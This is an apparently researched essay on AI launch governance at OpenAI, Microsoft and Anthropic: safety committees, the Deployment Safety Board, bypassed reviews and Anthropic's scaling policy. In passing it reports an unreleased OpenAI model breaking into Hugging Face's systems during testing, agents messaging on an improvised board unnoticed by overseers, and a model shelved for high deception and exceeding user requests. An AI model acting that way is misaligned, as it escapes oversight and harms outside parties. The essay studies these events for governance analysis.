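The SAG depends on other staff for its evidence. OpenAI's preparedness team had the job of assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). That would have been about a week before OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra.

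On August 18, OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

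Despite the denial, the two accounts agree, as Constantin noted, that separate senior staff are in charge of separate risks. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. The spokesperson's statement named no head of preparedness, although the Frontier Governance Framework had listed that post in May, alongside a head of safety systems.

Specialists might well produce better tests in their own fields, but OpenAI may have lost a group whose main job was to compare risks across fields and tell the SAG when the evidence is weak. If Jain's staff still do that together, the change may be small. Public accounts don't show whether they do, and they don't show that the reorganization affected the Astra decision.

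### The unfinished rewrite

On the day of the denial, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gave two reasons: Astra might have reached the Critical level, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during internal testing in July and did not involve Astra.

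A launch review could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model did the damage before anyone proposed to release it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Version 2 can cover a model during development, but only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it might pose a severe risk, so an underestimate can keep a dangerous model out of the process altogether.

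OpenAI wanted a broader approach that combined safeguards for training and deployment. On September 28, it wrote in its guidelines on safety cases that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, three months after the release of the first Critical model.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before each new stage, and the SAG may check the decisions made in these reviews, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November policy. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if staff disagree about whether to publish it, the SAG itself now decides.

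## OpenAI: what the board's safety committee can stop

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to launch a model, but the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold the launch back. The directors of 2022 and 2023 had a stronger power, since they could fire the chief executive, but two of them say they lacked the information to oversee what he released.

### What the earlier board did not know

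Helen Toner was a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in *The Economist* that month that Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols.

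The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Firing the chief executive is a blunt way to control launches, and directors can't use it to stop a launch they haven't heard about.

Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a law firm's review, which found that worries about product safety had not led to the firing. Their reply helps explain why managers might have seen ChatGPT as a minor launch, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board.

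The dispute came up again in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Former directors criticized Altman's honesty and integrity under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), and Fortune reported that Altman testified to rebut them. Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, and asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, according to the Piedmont Exedra. His answer to this hypothetical is not evidence that the events took place.

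### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. Less than 10 days earlier, the company had dissolved its Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024), which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consisted of four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to assess OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

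In September 2024, the board dropped Altman and the employees from the committee. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording left it unclear whether the SSC could act alone. In February, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the SSC without mentioning the full board. A delay with no time limit amounts to a veto if the committee also decides when its concerns have been addressed.

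The September post also promised a unified safety framework that the SSC would approve. But under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, issued the following April, leadership makes the final decision on changes. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the SSC approves changes in a separate step.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which now runs the business and is still controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for not objecting to the change.

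The most exact public description of the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power to stop a launch is in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it could stop a model that had passed every test in the Preparedness Framework.

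Several other clauses support this power:

- The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- On those issues, SSC members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
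- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company's own duties come from its certificate of incorporation and its contracts with the nonprofit. If managers launched a model against the SSC's orders, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors or try to enforce its contracts. If the nonprofit did nothing, the attorney general could take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both have agreed to settle disputes.

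The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and does not say that users or employees can sue. It ends only if both parties agree in writing. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but that clause does not require the attorney general's consent. An attorney general who objected could cite the wording that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases.

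Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, quotes her as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

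Both offices would first have to learn of a breach. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The memorandum requires no such meetings with the SSC.

### How a launch reaches the committee

Company leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after launch, and it meets staff from the safety and security teams. In his trial testimony, Kolter referred to a "final review", before which members can ask for more data. If they aren't satisfied, they can require further safeguards or halt the release.

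The committee cannot order a launch. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, that the SSC has the final say on models such as Astra. This is true when the SSC refuses a launch, but if it has no objection, the chief executive can still decide to wait.

The extent of the veto is less clear. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee's work includes chatbots' effects on mental health as well as catastrophic risks. But the committee's power to halt covers releases, and OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The committee's approval right may also cover such testing, because the SSC oversees practices in both development and deployment. This could depend on the contract between the company and the nonprofit.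 OpenAI had not made that contract public by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to.

### Four weak points in the design

Like the 2022 board, the SSC depends on management for much of what it knows. Regular briefings are clearly better than learning about a launch from Twitter, but company leaders still choose what to put in them. Kolter's access to the company's board papers helps only when a problem has reached that board.

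Managers may also miss the problem. As early as May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. Some of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the SSC about these earlier signs.

Safety staff could be a second source of information for the committee. OpenAI dismissed three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote directly to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, warning that OpenAI's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The three were defending their own conduct, so this is one side of a dispute. But if they are right, the committee could stop hearing from the people best placed to tell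 it what a briefing left out.

The second weak point is that most SSC members also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. The others had to put the mission first on safety questions while also serving as directors of a business that could lose money from a delay. OpenAI must give such directors annual training on their separate duties, but outsiders cannot easily tell what motivated a director's vote. D'Angelo has another tie to the company because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

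The overlap has since shrunk a little. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet, about seven weeks before the deadline, California's demand for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. If the earlier members all stayed, two of the committee's five members are now outside the company's board.

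Christiano also advises the US government body that tests frontier models, and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. As a member of the SSC, he is therefore unlikely to treat a launch review as a formality.

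The third problem is time. Neither state's published terms set a minimum period between a briefing and a launch. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3. The SSC may have followed Astra for weeks before that, but if its part-time members had received the last important results on September 1, they would have had two days to read them and question the testers. They could have demanded more time, but that would have disrupted a launch that was almost ready.

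The fourth is staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any of them worked on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The October agreements let the SSC ask to borrow company employees. Those employees may know the models better than anyone the nonprofit could hire, but their careers depend on the managers whose decisions they would be checking.

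### What the committee has done

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the safety committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

At the trial on May 12, 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. He said that many other times, the committee had delayed a model by asking for information or data before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

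The testimony is good evidence that the SSC affects launch dates. It comes from the transcript as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI with little reason to exaggerate the committee's power. Outsiders apparently did not know about the two delays until a lawsuit revealed them, which fits the earlier point that a lack of public reports proves little about whether launches were delayed.

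It is harder to say how much the delays mattered, because the group's account doesn't name the models or give the reasons, and a delay could have lasted two days or two months. Kolter also spoke of requests, although the SSC has the power to give orders. If the company agreed to every request, the SSC may never have needed to use that power.

Less is known about the committee's part in the decisions of mid-2026. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face breach. When Christiano joined, a few days after Astra's release, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views.

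On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain is part of management, and her explanation leaves open whether the board's safety committee demanded the cancellation, agreed to it or heard about it afterward.

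### Whether a rarely used veto works

A veto may affect launches mostly before anyone uses it. A product team that knows the SSC will ask about unfinished tests has a reason to finish them before the briefing, and a chief executive who expects a refusal may never propose the launch. On this view, having only two formal delays in Kolter's first 20 months as chair could mean that the company was preparing its launches well. The requests for data give this argument some support, because they show that the committee could slow a launch without a formal order.

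When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony weakens that claim, at least for launch dates.

But part of Weissman's doubt remains. If management never resisted, there is no known case in which the SSC blocked a launch that the chief executive was determined to make. That could be because everyone respects the committee, or because it asks only for what management is willing to give. It would help to know how many launches the SSC reviewed, how long it delayed them and what changed during the delays.

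A stock market listing could make such a conflict more likely. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Once its shares trade publicly, delaying a launch could immediately lower their price, and directors who sit on both boards would hear from unhappy investors.

New shareholders would not automatically gain control over the Safety and Security Committee. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it can let other shareholders vote on directors. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its own rights. The nonprofit's board could still choose to give up the special shares.

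The SSC's approval right rests on a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the right would continue after the company goes public. The prospectus may settle the question, because companies going public usually have to disclose their most important governance agreements.

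## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board, and launches that went around it

OpenAI's board committee can hold back a launch by OpenAI, but Microsoft also releases OpenAI's models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, runs the models on its own servers and uses them in products such as the Bing search engine. If Microsoft puts a model into Bing that OpenAI has decided isn't ready, the public can use it anyway.

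A review at only one of the companies would also miss part of the risk. OpenAI's researchers trained the model and know how it did in tests. Microsoft's product teams write the model's instructions and decide whether it can search the web and how long a conversation can last. A model that behaves well in one product may behave badly in another. If each company runs its own review, each may assume the other has checked the difficult parts.

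### What the Deployment Safety Board covered

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, before any law required them. A model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the companies needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which presumably includes a later launch inside another product. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. By the time of that account, reviewers had examined several frontier models, including GPT-4.

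Such thresholds work best for a big new model. They are less helpful for a cheaper version of an approved model, a new feature, or a trial with few users, and the known disputes about the DSB concern these cases.

Little seems to be public about who sat on the board or how it voted, so it is unclear whether one company's members could block the other's launch. Its reviews may have been fairly rough at first. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says* (2026). An approval from 2022 should not be equated with the testing OpenAI did on Astra.

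### The test in India

In November 2022, some Bing users in India came across a chatbot called Sydney. Hardly anyone elsewhere noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft announced its new Bing and people began posting alarming conversations with it. Fortune (2023) and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) then traced the chatbot back to the earlier test. The coverage focused on the chatbot's rudeness, and the public did not yet know that Microsoft had used an early form of GPT-4 in India or that the DSB had not cleared it.

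The second part came out in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested the model without the DSB's approval. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed them beforehand. He said the DSB approved them later.

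Microsoft's admission makes this the best established of the DSB disputes, but OpenAI's part in it remains uncertain. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead, according to Madhyamam's summary in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

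*The Wall Street Journal* had reported something similar in 2023. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, OpenAI warned Microsoft that putting an early version of the model into Bing could produce "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. The warning concerned the chatbot Microsoft released in February, and it may or may not be the same advice that *The New Yorker* described. Either way, OpenAI could only advise, because Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users it needed to start a test without OpenAI's involvement.

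It also had commercial reasons not to wait. Business Today (2023) described tension between the companies, which were working together and competing for the same users. With a joint board, each company has to let a rival delay its products.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test informally, when an employee told an independent director about it after a board meeting, as Windows Central reported from a later *Wall Street Journal* account. Altman had been at that meeting but had not mentioned the test, so the directors could not ask him about it. The test had broken the main safety arrangement between the two companies, though Altman may have thought a small trial by another company was too minor to raise.

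Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the India test at the trial in May 2026. She said that the model posed little risk, but that the precedent mattered. Her team's job, the Piedmont Exedra reported, was to think about the dangers of much more capable AI. An early GPT-4 in a search engine was harmless by that standard, but she worried about what the companies would do with a later model. Microsoft tested first, got approval afterward and faced no known penalty, so a product team facing the same choice again would have less reason to wait.

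"Little risk" is fair if it refers to catastrophes. But Windows Central found that the chatbot's problems as an ordinary product were already visible in November. By February it was insulting and lying to users, and Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns. A review between November and February could have used the complaints from India to demand that limit before the wider launch. It is unclear whether anyone on the DSB saw those complaints.

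### Three features, one approval

In the winter of 2022, as OpenAI's directors discussed additions to GPT-4, Altman told them that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes this account from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

Hagey relied on insiders. The most important one here is Toner, who later voted to fire Altman, so her claim calls for some caution. But it is more specific than most complaints about Altman's honesty, because it concerns a number that the committee's paperwork could confirm or refute.

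Altman does not seem to have answered this claim in public. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he was trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so," according to OPB. There are innocent explanations. For example, the committee might have approved the other two features in principle, or on conditions not yet met, and someone might have told Altman simply that they were approved. Or he may have known that two approvals were missing. The published account doesn't show which of these happened, or whether OpenAI released either feature without clearance.

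The arrangement was fragile even if Altman made an honest mistake, because the directors learned what the committee had decided from the chief executive, whose company wanted to ship the features. If the committee had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they would have seen that it had approved only one of the three features, whatever Altman told them. Toner eventually found the discrepancy, but a director with less time or less suspicion might not have looked.

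### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The third dispute is about whether a model needed the board's approval. In her video deposition, Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more up-to-date version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Molo named it when questioning the nonprofit expert David Schizer, and an OpenAI lawyer named it when questioning co-founder Ilya Sutskever in October 2025. Some coverage confuses this dispute with the India test. SarkariForms, which reposted a Business Insider article, reports that former director Tasha McCauley connected GPT-4 Turbo with a launch in India, but the India test took place about a year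 before Turbo existed.

Sutskever's deposition shows how the claim reached the directors. In 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, which later became an exhibit. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that section all came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive and lawyer named in the heading. The section therefore doesn't independently corroborate Murati's testimony, since both rest on her account.

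Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand, and he said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. His admission weakens the memo considerably. It weakens Murati's account less, because she was describing a conversation she took part in.

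According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony supports only the second claim. If she doubted Altman and sent the model to the board anyway, his statement was false but the review took place. The jury never had to decide what happened.

Part of the trouble is that an exemption was plausible. The DSB's review depended on capability thresholds, and GPT-4 had already passed that review. A lawyer could reasonably have argued that a cheaper version of the same model did not need to pass again, and another could have answered that it was a new release with new behavior. When the rule leaves room for both views, an executive can believably say "legal says we're fine," and a colleague has to ask the lawyers whether it's true.

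### What would have made the board harder to avoid

The most useful change for the India test would have been a technical lock. OpenAI could have kept control of the access keys to unreleased models, or of the final weights, until the DSB recorded an approval. Microsoft could not then have launched on its own. But Microsoft paid billions of dollars partly for the right to use the models, and it would not want a competitor to be able to switch off its search engine. A lock that ended at the first approval would have covered the India test without giving OpenAI that power permanently.

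A lock on launches wouldn't help if people disagree about what needs approval. The companies could have replaced the judgment about capability with a test that anyone can apply, such as whether someone outside the two companies will use a model, version or feature that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) has not seen. Both the small trial in India and GPT-4 Turbo would have needed approval under that test. The DSB would have to review many harmless changes, so it would need a quick procedure for them, but its reviewers would decide what was harmless, rather than the team that wanted to launch.

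The remaining weakness was that people reported approvals to each other in conversation. A shared register could have listed each release and any exemption, signed by the lawyer who granted it. Toner could then have counted the approved features, and Murati could have looked up Kwon's opinion. The register would also have protected Altman if his account was right.

### Whether the board still exists

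Neither company appears to have announced the end of the DSB, but it has no obvious place in their current procedures. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's launches go through the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, with oversight by the board's safety committee, and none of these steps requires Microsoft's agreement.

The reason for having a joint board still applies. In October 2025, the companies signed a new agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Those rights include models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain in their announcement who decides what is appropriate. OpenAI's safety committee can halt OpenAI's releases, but whether it could stop Microsoft from launching a model Microsoft already has would depend on the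 companies' contract.

### How Microsoft approves its own launches

Microsoft also trains its own models, and since 2025 it has offered Anthropic's models in some of its products. A joint board with OpenAI would have no obvious say over either. Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for its own most capable models in February 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI used the same name for a different document.

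Microsoft's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy (including AI research), and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff start with benchmark tests meant to give early warning. If a model shows signs of one of these abilities, they test it in more depth, with experts trying to draw out the worst it can do. They then rate the risk from low to critical. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

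The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision and sign it. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. As at OpenAI, executives accept that remaining risk. Microsoft assigns the decision to governance officers rather than naming the chief executive, which could make it somewhat more independent of the product teams, depending on who the officers are and whom they delegate to.

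The framework doesn't give any committee of Microsoft's board a veto like the one OpenAI's safety committee has. It does require a written case for each deployment of a high-risk model, which is better than verbal approval. Whether this requirement would catch another launch like the one in India depends partly on whether Microsoft counts a small live trial as a deployment.

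## Anthropic: a scaling officer, the chief executive and the board

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must both approve the risk assessment behind the company's launches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives them "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. This version, the fifth that year, took effect on July 8 and appears to have still been in force in early December. An ordinary launch does not need the approval of the board or of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

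### Two signatures

Specialists in each type of threat draft the Risk Report. Anthropic then asks others in the company to look for weak methods, gaps in reasoning and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the RSO receive the internal feedback with the report, so they should see objections that the drafters rejected. The board and the trust get the same feedback, but only after the two executives have approved the report.

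Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as RSO in October 2024. Besides approving deployments, the RSO checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Because the decision is joint, a literal reading of the policy gives each of them a veto. But an RSO who refused to sign would be blocking the head of the company, and the policy does not protect the RSO from removal. A co-founder is harder to remove than an ordinary employee, though he probably also has a larger financial stake in the launch.

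The board and the trust have a bigger role when Anthropic relies on a comparison with its rivals. Suppose it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, but that its new model adds little to that risk because rivals already sell similar ones. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which is the closest the trust comes to a veto.

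Whether the rule applies depends on how Anthropic describes the risk. In its August 2026 report, the company rated the risks from misaligned models and from automated research as low, so it doesn't need to rely on the comparison with rivals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve that rating.

Another weakness is that launches are more frequent than Risk Reports. For a launch between reports, the policy calls for the RSO's approval but does not require telling the board. The trust gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, but they have no fixed schedule. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was stricter on this point because it required the two executives to share any decision to deploy a model, along with the evidence, with the board and the trust before moving forward.

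### The rule before 2026

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how the company judged whether a model needed stronger ones. Anthropic dropped its fixed list of tests and instead required staff to make the case, in a Capability Report, that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If a model needed stronger safeguards, a Safeguards Report covered them.

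The change put the burden of proof on the people who wanted weaker safeguards, and inconclusive tests did not meet it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on May 22, 2025. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. In one trial that Anthropic described in the system card, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a bioweapons planning task as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it.

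Version 2.2, which Anthropic had put into effect eight days earlier, allowed deployment in two cases. A model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds could be deployed with the existing ASL-2 safeguards. One that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that it didn't need even stronger ones.

Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far from the threshold or that it had passed it. Releasing it under the lower standard required a positive case for safety, so Anthropic treated the model as if it had passed the threshold. It released Opus 4 with classifiers aimed at weapons requests and tighter security for the weights, and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

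According to the system card, the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticized it. Because the first results were hard to interpret, the teams went through several more rounds before the material went to Kaplan, as RSO, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive. The policy gave the two of them the decision.

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule here, and this had drawbacks, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. But the launch did not test Anthropic's promise to withhold a model, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in time. Anthropic had been building them since at least October 2024, when it published its plans for them. The rule determined how Anthropic released the model, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have waited six months if the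 classifiers hadn't worked.

The company had also just narrowed the standard it needed to meet. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal the weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it months before the launch.

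Safeguards also have to keep working after the release decision. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### What the 2026 rewrite did to the pause commitment

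Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on February 24, removed the general promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 keeps some narrower commitments:

- **Kept:** Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.
- **Replaced with a condition about Anthropic's lead:** If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
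- **Replaced with a condition about rivals' safety:** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- **Weakened:** If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

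A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That requires either that AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation.

For later dangers, the strictest standards are now recommendations to the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, a level that the research organization RAND defines as resisting most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans at that point to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work and publish Risk Reports.

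Anthropic's main reason is that it can't control the overall danger alone. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would determine how fast the field moves, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also found that listing the exact controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company protects the public only if others don't quickly go ahead with similar models. But Anthropic itself writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had caused the problem it feared. Still, withdrawing a promise openly and in advance is better than breaking it during a launch.

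Critics object that people had relied on the promise. One recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject, and had invited the critic to hold the company to it. If employees joined, or critics held back, because of that commitment, changing the policy is more than a technical update. The new conditional promises are harder to rely on, because outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its rivals.

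The two conditions also don't cover what may be the most common case, in which a competitor is close behind and has poor or unknown safety measures. Anthropic then has no clear lead and no strong evidence that its rivals are safe, so neither duty to delay applies.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's direction and the second a particular model. But even a model that clearly met the threshold would not trigger a mandatory delay if OpenAI were close behind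 with safeguards that Anthropic could not assess.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused general releases of new frontier models later that month. The old policy would have required a pause if adequate safeguards were lacking, but now the decision is usually up to management.

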